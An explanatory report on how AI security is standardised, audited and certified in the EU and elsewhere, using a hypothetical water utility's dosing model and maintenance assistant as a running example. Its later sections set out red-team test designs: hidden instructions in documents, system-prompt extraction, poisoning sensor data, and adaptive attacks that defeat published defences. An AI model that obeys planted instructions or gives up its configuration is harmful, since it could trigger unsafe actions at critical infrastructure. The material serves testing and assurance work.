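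So far only EN 18286 has completed the process under the AI Act. It covers the quality-management system of a company that provides AI, meaning its procedures for designing, checking and correcting its systems. Its enquiry began in late 2025, and iTeh Standards lists a formal vote that closed in June 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was about a year after the enquiry began. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would reach the Official Journal around May 2027.

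### What the AI Act requires

A standard becomes a harmonised standard when it is published in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but then have to make the case themselves. EN 304 223 gives no such presumption, and prEN 18282 would not give one for conventional security, which it excludes.

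The requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, lists cybersecurity alongside matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Late standards have delayed the whole timetable. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, a deadline later moved to August 2025. They missed both dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

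Who assesses a system depends on its use. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments under EU law.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
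| Other listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, education and employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | Whoever must assess the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

The utility is the provider of its dosing model because it developed the model and put it into service. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* places critical infrastructure in the group with the December 2027 deadline. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, so the utility has to decide whether the dosing model is such a component.

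The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation. If the utility relies on the model to keep the water safe, the model is probably high-risk. The definition therefore gives the utility a reason to describe the model as a way to save chlorine, because it can then argue that Article 15 does not apply. An authority might disagree, since a wrong dose can make people ill either way.

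Even if the model is high-risk, the utility would assess it without a notified body. Staff would check it against the requirements, prepare the technical documentation and sign a declaration, and nobody would issue a certificate. The maintenance assistant is the plant's AI system most exposed to prompt injection, but it is probably not high-risk, because opening work orders is not a safety function. In that case, Article 15 would not apply to it.

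For biometric systems, harmonised standards reduce the need for outside assessment. Until they are available, a notified body must assess a face-recognition system for identifying people. Once the EU has cited standards for all the requirements, a provider that applies them fully can assess its own system. Approval of prEN 18282 could therefore lead to fewer certificates in the part of the AI Act where notified bodies matter most.

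The Act addresses the retraining problem, which IEC 62443 has not solved. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. However, if a system continues to learn, the provider can describe planned changes in the first assessment, and those changes then do not count as substantial. The utility could describe the monthly retraining, the data it will use and how far the model's behaviour may change. A new type of sensor or a different model would fall outside that description and might require another assessment.

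Some certificates can also give a presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act, which Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, calls "bounded". The certificate must come from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, the EU law that provides for European security certification schemes, and the Official Journal must have published a reference to that scheme. The presumption then applies only to the Article 15 requirements that the certificate covers. ISO 27001 and ISASecure certificates do not qualify, because neither comes from a Cybersecurity Act scheme. A European scheme for AI security could make certificates much more valuable for Article 15, even to providers allowed to assess themselves.

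*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the Digital Omnibus, explains that the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the rules under the EU's machinery regulation, with 2 August 2028 as the intended date. Until then, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show conformity. A maker of AI-controlled packing machines might therefore use prEN 18282 even though its main duties will come from machinery law.

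According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, the committee responsible for prEN 18282 had 35 standards and other documents in development in July. One was prEN 18285, a framework for conformity assessment, so providers and notified bodies lacked both the security requirements and a common method of assessment.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

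The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers more products than the AI Act's high-risk rules. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk rules. The CRA would cover the maintenance assistant if a supplier sold it as a finished product, but not the dosing model, which the utility built for itself and does not sell.

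For a product that falls under both the CRA and the AI Act, meeting the CRA's security requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided that the manufacturer's declaration shows the required level of protection. The CRA also requires an outside assessor to check the cybersecurity of certain important or critical products, even where the AI Act alone would let the provider assess the system itself. For those products, the CRA could create more work for certification bodies than the AI Act would.

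The CRA's requirements for language models are less clear. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and every supplier of an assistant knows that prompt injection through hidden instructions sometimes works. If that counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, few assistants could go on sale, but if it does not, a supplier could comply without making its model more resistant. A sensible middle position would be to assess the whole product and pass an assistant if a successful injection could not lead to a harmful action.

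The first standard for the CRA, published on 18 November 2026, is unlikely to settle this. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles for a product's whole life, from design to decommissioning, and does not mention AI. More than 30 standards are in preparation, many for particular types of product.

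The draft European amendment to IEC 62443-4-1, which BSI published in March 2026, could connect the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) to industrial certification. Part 4-1 already covers threat modelling, testing and vulnerability handling, which the CRA also expects from manufacturers. If the Commission cited an amended Part 4-1 under the CRA, a supplier could use the process behind its existing certificate to help meet a legal duty. Any AI clauses the committees later added would then reach suppliers through the law as well as customers' contracts. Without such clauses, the amendment would strengthen Part 4-1's legal position but would not require assessors to examine a model's behaviour.

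### NIST's voluntary approach

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, is writing voluntary AI security guidance. It published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It suggests which outcomes organisations should prioritise for each task.

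NIST's control overlays go into more detail. The agency proposed them in August 2025 as additions to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for government systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. The five proposed overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The water utility could use the predictive AI overlay for its dosing model and the single-agent overlay for its maintenance assistant, whereas EN 304 223 applies the same provisions to both.

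NIST does not certify organisations against either document, and private companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The documents could still become binding in some cases. US federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53, so an agency could adopt an overlay for its own systems and require it from contractors. NIST can also revise its guidance without waiting for national standards bodies to vote, which is useful while attacks on agents are changing quickly.

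### Legal force or technical content?

A law can make organisations adopt a security standard. Germany's network operators got ISO 27001 certificates by 2018 because their regulator required it, while few organisations worldwide had voluntarily certified their AI management systems by early 2026. Because providers risk a fine of 3% of turnover, more of them will probably read prEN 18282 than would read a better-written voluntary standard.

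But the German rule required a certificate, whereas the AI Act requires a secure system and lets most providers assess its security themselves. The Act's main effect on security will therefore probably be a lot of self-assessment, with new certificates mostly for biometrics and products that already need outside approval. Some providers will still choose to pay for an independent audit to reassure customers or to have evidence if an authority investigates.

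A standard's technical content affects what a certificate means more than legal compulsion does. A law that required every water utility to certify its AI against EN 304 223 would produce many certificates, but a utility could get one without showing how often its assistant obeys a hidden instruction. prEN 18282 comes closer to requiring that evidence, since it includes requirements for adversarial testing and acceptance criteria. However, its rule on alternative measures leaves much to the assessor's judgment. The first notified bodies to apply it will have to decide how strong a provider's justification must be, and leniency would undo much of what the law gained by making the requirements compulsory.

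## Who may certify AI security, and how auditors are trained and paid

If the certification body that audits the water utility's ISMS also wants to offer certificates for AI, the accreditation it needs depends on what it plans to certify.

| What it certifies | General rules | Additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| An ISMS, to ISO 27001 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 27006-1 |
| An AI management system, to ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
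| A product, such as a component to IEC 62443-4-2 | ISO/IEC 17065 | Those of the certification scheme |

The certification body already follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all management systems. To certify against ISO/IEC 42001, it must also meet the extra rules in ISO/IEC 42006. Certifying that the maintenance assistant resists hidden instructions would be product certification, for which the body would need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065. Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

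If ISO 27001 gained an AI control in Annex A, every body accredited for the standard could audit that control without a separate AI accreditation, once its auditors had learned about it. This would be the quickest way to get AI security into many audits, but most of the auditors would have little experience of AI.

### What an accreditation body checks

NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, starts assessing a certification body by reviewing its documents. The checklist for this, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, goes through ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 clause by clause. The certification body notes where its own procedures deal with each clause, and the assessors mark whether it complies. The clauses cover matters such as legal responsibility, insurance, conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, audit time and complaints,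 but not how often attacks on certified clients succeed.

Assessors also watch the certification body's auditors at work, which accreditation bodies call witnessing. In September 2025 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

The American accreditation body, ANAB, launched its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, a month after ISO published the standard. By October it had accredited the programme's first certification body, Schellman, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024).

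UKAS took longer, granting its first accreditation, to BSI, in November 2025, almost two years after the standard came out. It had asked certification bodies to express an interest by the end of March 2024 and had six applications by July, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). In its *Pilot accreditation update*, UKAS put the number at eight and planned to start assessments that autumn, but warned that ISO/IEC 42006, then unfinished, might affect the timing. It was also still working out what its own assessors needed to know.

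Canada's accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, began a two-track pilot before ISO had published ISO/IEC 42001 (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). One track assessed an organisation's AI management system against the draft standard, and the other reviewed AI products and services under the rules for product certification. The Council then accredited its first certification body, MHM Advisory, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006.

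The pilot's main lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. For higher-risk uses, Sartoretto recommends pairing it with sector-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety certification does. Without these additions, two auditors can interpret the same requirement differently, and an assessor observing an audit has little to compare it with.

Certification bodies can sell certificates before gaining accreditation. In its 2025 *Second call for expression of interest*, UKAS asked applicants how many non-accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates they had issued, and in which countries. A customer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore check that it names an accreditation body as well as the certifier.

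### Who may audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to a university level;
- four or more years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, and a minimum of one year's work connected with AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor;
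- continuing professional development.

The standard does not specify what the year of AI work must involve. Someone who trained models for a year would meet the requirement, and someone who spent the year managing the purchase of a chatbot might too.

Each auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but a team can divide the technical subjects among its members. Together they must know all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, data science and machine learning methods, and the laws that apply to AI. If there are signs of serious harm to people, they must also be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed. The certification body must set further criteria for the client's technical field, such as image recognition or language processing, and for the AI's use, such as fraud detection or healthcare.

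Knowledge of information security is required only "if applicable". None of the competence rules mentions data poisoning, prompt injection or testing a model under attack. A team could therefore qualify to audit the utility's AI management system even if no one on it had ever tested a model in this way. This is consistent with ISO/IEC 42001, which has no technical security controls of its own, but it makes accreditation for the standard weak evidence that a body could certify AI security.

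A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, supervised by someone who has led or conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such supervisors existed when the standard appeared, so ISO allows a transition period, until the end of 2027, in which three ISO 27001 audits can take the place of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The person who leads the utility's first AI audit may therefore have learned to lead only on ISO 27001 audits.

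The rules also require the certification body to ask the client before the audit whether it will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The utility, for instance, might reasonably refuse to send its sensor history to an auditor's laptop but offer to let the auditor view it on site under supervision.

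### The ban on consulting

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that they may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment".

If the auditors find that the utility has no way to detect false sensor records, they can note the gap but cannot recommend a tool to close it, since they would be auditing their own advice the following year. They may point out an opportunity for improvement as long as they do not propose a specific solution. Staff of the certification body may teach public courses, but not courses designed for one client.

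Under the general standard, an auditor who has advised a client should normally wait at least two years before auditing that client, and the person who decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. A certification body also may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper if the client used a particular consultant. For ISO/IEC 42001, it may not outsource audits to another company, although it may hire individual auditors on contract.

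These rules remove the conflict of interest between selling advice and auditing the result, but the certification body still depends on the client for the audit fee. A client that finds an auditor too strict can switch to another.

### Ten days for two AI systems

Audit time depends mainly on the client's headcount. For ISO 27001, the count starts from everyone in the scope of the ISMS. For ISO/IEC 42001, it covers only people involved in the life cycle of AI systems, and audit time also depends on whether the client makes AI, uses it or does both. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an American accounting firm, gives the following auditor days and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006. The last column comes from an example by European Accreditation (2024), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies.

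| People counted | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles | ISO 27001 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | 6 | 4 | 8 | not given |
| 46 to 65 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 10 (for 50 people) |
| 126 to 175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 | 13 (for 150 people) |

At the two organization sizes where the figures can be compared, an audit of an AI producer takes exactly as long as an ISO 27001 audit of an organization with the same number of people.

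Suppose the utility has 150 employees. Three engineers work full time on the two AI systems. Four people in IT and security spend half their time on them, as do a risk manager and a lawyer. Another 24 operators and maintenance workers spend a quarter of their time using the AI. Sensiba advises adding up the hours as full-time equivalents:

3 + (4 × ½) + (2 × ½) + (24 × ¼) = 12 people

The utility trains one AI system and uses both, so it has several roles and needs eight auditor days. The certification body then adjusts this figure. The Irish certifier NSAI says it scores factors such as regulated sectors, complex AI, high-risk uses and outside suppliers, and changes the time by a percentage. Water supply is regulated and a wrong dose could make people ill, so an increase is likely. If the certification body adds a quarter, the total is ten days, or one working week for two auditors.

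The ten days also have to cover the auditors' internal discussions and their report. If those and the meetings take two days, 64 hours remain, assuming eight-hour days. ISO/IEC 42001 has seven clauses of requirements and 38 controls, so the auditors have about 85 minutes per clause or control to assess both AI systems.

A serious test of one AI system would not fit into this schedule. For example, testing the assistant with 300 documents containing hidden instructions would take 50 hours if a tester needed ten minutes to write, run and check each test. That would take up more than six of the eight remaining days and cover only one kind of attack on one of the two systems. Software could shorten the work, but somebody would still have to adapt the attacks to the utility's assistant and its list of prohibited actions.

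The auditors' job is to check that the utility tests its AI systems and acts on the results, not to do the testing themselves. In 85 minutes, they can read a test report and question the engineer who wrote it. The usefulness of this check depends on the auditor's skill. If the report showed 300 passes, only an auditor who understands prompt injection would notice if all 300 documents used the same sentence.

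Adding AI controls to ISO 27001 would make audit time even scarcer unless ISO also changed the audit-time rules. Those rules start from the number of employees, so the utility's 150 employees give 13 days for an ISMS audit with 93 controls in Annex A, and a few more controls would not raise that figure. The certification body could add time for complexity, but it would have to justify a higher price than competitors who did not. It may also reduce the employee count. Under the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1, the body may replace the number of people who do identical work with its square root, so that 49 technicians count as seven, as European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* shows. This makes sense for checking whether staff follow a procedure, since auditors learn little from the 49th technician that they didn't learn from the first seven.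 But an AI system built by one engineer can need as much examination as one built by 50.

ISO/IEC 42006 counts technical experts' on-site work towards the required audit time, whereas the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 do not. A certification body could therefore bring in a machine-learning engineer for two of the ten days without extending the audit, but it would have two fewer days for everything else.

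### How many bodies and auditors there are

No complete public count of bodies accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 seems to exist, but announcements name at least eight. Besides Schellman, BSI and MHM Advisory, they are:

- DQS (2026), a German certification body that ANAB accredited in February;
- ISOQAR, which UKAS had accredited by March, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026);
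- LRQA, also accredited by UKAS;
- Perry Johnson Registrars, in PJR's *Perry Johnson Registrars Achieves ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*;
- ControlCase, which received its accreditation from ANAB in August 2026.

The true number is probably considerably higher. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, a post first published in August 2024, mentions 15 applicants to ANAB alone, and in September 2025 UKAS had seven bodies close to accreditation and 12 more at an earlier stage. This is still a small part of the industry. IAF (2025) counted 7,513 accredited bodies worldwide for management systems of all kinds at the end of 2024, and 4,591 for products.

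Some bodies hold several accreditations, and each extra one adds an announcement without adding auditors. By March 2026, for example, BSI had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States (BSI, 2026).

There is even less information on the auditors themselves. The signs of a shortage are indirect. ISO had to let ISO 27001 audits count as experience for team leaders, and UKAS has hired specialists on contract and publicly appealed for more technical experts. People who can train and attack models can also earn good money doing so, which makes it hard to recruit them as auditors.

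Certificates for individual auditors have started to appear. In August 2026 UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB (2026) to certify people as lead auditors and lead implementers for ISO/IEC 42001. TRECCERT offers a similar certificate with ANAB's accreditation. These schemes can fairly quickly produce more people who know the standard. They are less likely to produce people who can judge whether a model was tested well, since that takes practice with models.

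A new Illinois law will add to the demand for auditors. Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so there will be few audits. But each audit requires people who understand the most advanced models, and nearly all of those people work, or recently worked, for the companies being audited. Losing a client would also be hard on an auditor, because there are so few possible clients.

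### When the client pays the auditor

The water utility chooses its certification body, negotiates the fee and pays it. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects audits comes from pollution control in India. In Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

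The two-year field experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the existing system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

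Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' personal honesty.

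In security certification, as in Gujarat's old audit system, the client can choose a lenient auditor, a bad report costs the client money, and the people who rely on the report rarely see how the auditor reached it. The existing rules for management-system audits also give the client a good deal of control. The certification body must agree the dates with the client in advance and name the auditors early enough for the client to object to one. The client and the certification body also know beforehand when assessors from the accreditation body will come to watch. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors under the new system did not know which of their readings would be checked.

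Security audits differ from the pollution audits in Gujarat. A second team can re-measure the dust from a chimney, but an ISO 27001 auditor judges whether a risk assessment is adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. This makes leniency harder to detect, and probably easier for auditors to justify to themselves. On the other hand, the pollution audits were compulsory and the plants had no reason to want accurate ones, while some companies seek ISO 27001 certification because they want to find their weaknesses. The Gujarat figures therefore don't apply to security audits. The experiment also can't show clearly which changes had the most effect, since the researchers introduced them largely as a package.

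An AI test would be closer to the pollution case than an ordinary ISMS audit is. If a certification body reported that the assistant obeyed none of 300 hidden instructions, a second laboratory could repeat the test on the same version. Some variation would be normal, but if the assistant obeyed 20% of the instructions in the second test, the difference would need explaining. Measurable requirements would therefore make it easier to check auditors as well as clients.

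### A disputed case from 2026

In March 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on accusations against Delve, an American start-up that sells software for obtaining security and privacy certifications. An anonymous author, who claimed to have worked for a former customer, alleged that Delve had misled hundreds of customers into believing they were compliant. The author said that the platform supplied evidence of meetings and tests that never took place, and that the audit firms approved the resulting reports without proper checks.

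Delve called the accusations misleading. It said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. It described the allegedly made-up evidence as templates to help customers document their own processes, which other compliance platforms also offer.

The accusations do not show how common false reports are, but even Delve's own account describes a market in which the company that helps a customer prepare for an audit can also introduce the auditor. Auditors who depend on such a company for customers have a reason to please it, even if nobody invents evidence. To prevent a similar problem, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies to market their services as linked with a consultant's. AI increases the concern because it can write a plausible risk assessment or set of meeting minutes in seconds,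 and an auditor who mostly reads documents would struggle to tell them from real ones.

### The certification bodies' defence

Certification bodies argue that accreditation solves these problems. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, whom Sartoretto quotes, warns against cheap offers from unaccredited certifiers, because nobody independent has examined their competence or impartiality. In his view, an accredited certificate comes from a process that others can repeat and defend, and that foreign markets recognise. BSI likewise presents its accreditations as confirmation that it works consistently, competently and impartially. Both companies profit from this argument, but it is reasonable. An accredited body risks a suspension that would affect all its clients, and its rules on consulting and on separate certification decisions are stricter than an unaccredited competitor's.

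The payment arrangement also has practical advantages. Clients can choose an auditor who knows their industry, and certification bodies compete on service and price. Nobody has to set up a public agency to assign auditors in more than a hundred countries. Random assignment might send the water utility an auditor who has only audited banks, which would be a loss while so few auditors understand AI.

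The defence is weakest on detection. Accreditation assessors read procedures and watch a few audits, but the auditors know they are being watched, so assessors are much more likely to catch incompetence than leniency. A modest reform would keep the client's choice of auditor and borrow only the repeat checks from Gujarat. Each year, an accreditation body could select, say, one certificate in 50 at random and send a different team to repeat part of the audit, without telling the first team in advance. Certification bodies could share the cost through their accreditation fees, which would slightly raise the price of every certificate.

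## How a certification body could test an AI system

A second team can check the first team's work only if both can run the same test, and few such tests exist for AI security. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that BSI started its AI assurance schemes in October as demand for independent testing grew. They cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management. A language model that performs well can still be vulnerable to attack. For example, an assistant can summarise pump manuals perfectly and still follow an instruction hidden in one.

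### Published test methods

ETSI has turned a list of security provisions into a test specification before. In 2020 it published EN 303 645, a security baseline for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. A year later it published TS 103 701, which gives laboratories test cases for the baseline's provisions. The manufacturer fills in forms stating which provisions the device meets and how. The laboratory checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision, then whether the device matches the description. For passwords, the laboratory reads the manufacturer's description of how it generates them, judges whether an attacker could guess the pattern, and inspects a real device.

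The equivalent for AI is TS 104 216. ETSI refers readers of EN 304 223 to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development, and no text appears to be public yet. The method for consumer devices would work for many of EN 304 223's provisions, such as those on asset inventories, access permissions and vulnerability disclosure policies. It would work less well for the provision that AI systems must withstand adversarial attacks, because a laboratory cannot test this by comparing a design with a description. The laboratory would need to know which attack to use, how many attempts to make and what result counts as a pass.

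The final draft of CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists the problem of turning general terms into something measurable as one of the gaps in assessing AI.

Clause 11 of the draft European standard prEN 18282 covers testing in about four pages. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) includes headings for five kinds of test. The right-hand columns below illustrate how a tester might apply them to the water plant, and do not come from the draft.

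| Heading in clause 11 | Possible test at the water plant | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance testing | Falsify 1% of the records in a copy of the sensor history and retrain the dosing model | Whether data checks catch the changes, and how far the recommended dose moves |
| Adversarial testing | Hide instructions in documents for the assistant; slightly alter the dosing model's readings | Share of attempts that cause a prohibited action or an unsafe dose |
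| Confidentiality testing | Try to extract the assistant's system prompt or copy the dosing model | How much the tester recovers, and after how many queries |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Search for rare conditions in which the dosing model is already wrong | Size of the error, and whether an attacker could bring the conditions about |
| Composite and red-team testing | Give testers a contractor's account and a week to cause harm by any route | Whether they succeed, and how long it takes |

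Other headings cover when to test during a system's life, what the attacker is assumed to know, how the tests are designed and what the acceptance criteria are.

### Testing the maintenance assistant step by step

Suppose the utility asks a certification body to test whether its maintenance assistant can resist hidden instructions. The tester first records exactly which system the result will apply to. That system includes the language model, its system prompt, the software that extracts text from PDFs, any filters, and the account the assistant uses to open work orders. Each of these can change the result. For example, if the extraction software drops white text on a white page, instructions hidden that way never reach the model.

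The tester identifies the model by its cryptographic hash, a short code, computed from the model file, that changes if the file does. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they pass on. The tester also identifies the settings, because CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft of prEN 18282, counts system prompts, execution settings and integration settings as part of a system's configuration.

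The next decision is how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) includes a group of techniques "requiring zero knowledge" of the model, for testers who can see only its outputs. That assumption would make the assistant look more secure than it is, because the utility downloaded its model from a public repository, and an attacker can download the same file and practise on it. The tester should have the same access as a realistic attacker, who has the weights but not the system prompt.

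The limits on the attacker include working hours, the number of documents they may send, and how much of the results they can see. An outsider who emails a manual to the utility may never learn whether it led to a work order, while an employee can look it up. Common Criteria, an older international scheme for certifying IT products, already rates attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment they require. A scheme for AI could reuse those factors.

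The tester could write 300 attack documents using at least ten techniques, as in the illustrative component requirement for IEC 62443-4-2. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, ETSI's TR 103 910 recommends risk-based testing, which means running more tests where a failure would be worse. The tester might therefore aim 200 documents at the chlorine alarm and the pumps, and the rest at prohibited actions that would do less harm, such as ordering unnecessary parts.

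Some testers also measure coverage. One measure in ETSI's 2024 report is neuron coverage, roughly the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate. High coverage suggests varied inputs, but it doesn't show that they included the one a real attacker would use.

The tests should run on a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy work-order system. The tester can also run the same documents on a version with its protections switched off. If the hidden instructions work 120 times out of 300 on that version and never on the protected one, the protections are effective against those attacks. If they never work on either version, the attacks may have been weak. The tester should also include ordinary documents, because an assistant that never opens a work order would otherwise pass.

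A program can check the dummy system for prohibited work orders, so this test needs little judgment. Judging whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice is harder, and testers often use another language model to grade the answers. The grader can be wrong, or an attack can fool it too. ETSI's specification on continuous auditing, TS 104 008, requires the assessor to account for the uncertainty of any AI in the testing tool.

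The test report should give the exact configuration, the attacker's assumed knowledge and budget, the number of attempts and successes for each technique, and any earlier attempt at certification. A customer could then distinguish a product that withstood 300 copied attacks from one that withstood a week of attacks by two skilled people, even if both passed.

### What a clean result proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

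(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With no successes in 300 tests, the true attack success rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. A few successes raise the bound:

| Successes observed | Upper bound after 300 tests | Upper bound after 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.56% |

An attacker who can try repeatedly may well succeed even if each attempt has only a 1% chance. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the utility would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.05% per attempt. Demonstrating this would take roughly 5,800 tests without a success. At ten minutes per test, manual testing would take nearly 1,000 hours, so a scheme that wanted this level of evidence would have to automate most of the work.

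A rule that allows no failures would also reject some good products. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the bound, would still fail a 300-document test about a quarter of the time. Suppliers would want to try again, but repeated attempts make a poor product more likely to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each test, so a supplier who took ten fresh tests without improving it would have a 40% chance of passing at least one. A scheme should therefore limit retests, require suppliers to explain what they changed, and count results from other laboratories.

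### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume independent attempts, but documents that use the same technique tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of documents per technique and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 documents per technique and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1% to between 6% and 7%. If the results within each technique were identical, the tester would have only ten independent results and a bound of about 26%.

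Attackers also don't choose techniques at random. Suppose nine of the ten techniques never work on the assistant and the tenth works one time in ten. The average success rate is 1%, so ten random attempts would have about a 10% chance of success, but an attacker who used only the working technique would have a 65% chance over the same ten attempts. Thirty test documents would probably reveal that technique, but only if the tester had thought of it. On the other hand, an attacker who repeats a technique that never works gains nothing from 100 attempts. The 63% figure therefore only illustrates the effect of persistence, and it could be too high or too low for a particular attacker.

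Research has found large gaps between how defences perform in fixed tests and in adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its own rules). In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Since late 2025, some model developers have also reported how often attacks succeed after one, ten and 100 attempts, and the rate can rise steeply.

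Models do better on fixed tests partly because developers can train them on those tests, or on similar attacks, in advance. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an input and revises it based on what came close to working. At the water plant, the attacker could do most of this on a downloaded copy of the model and send the utility only the finished document.

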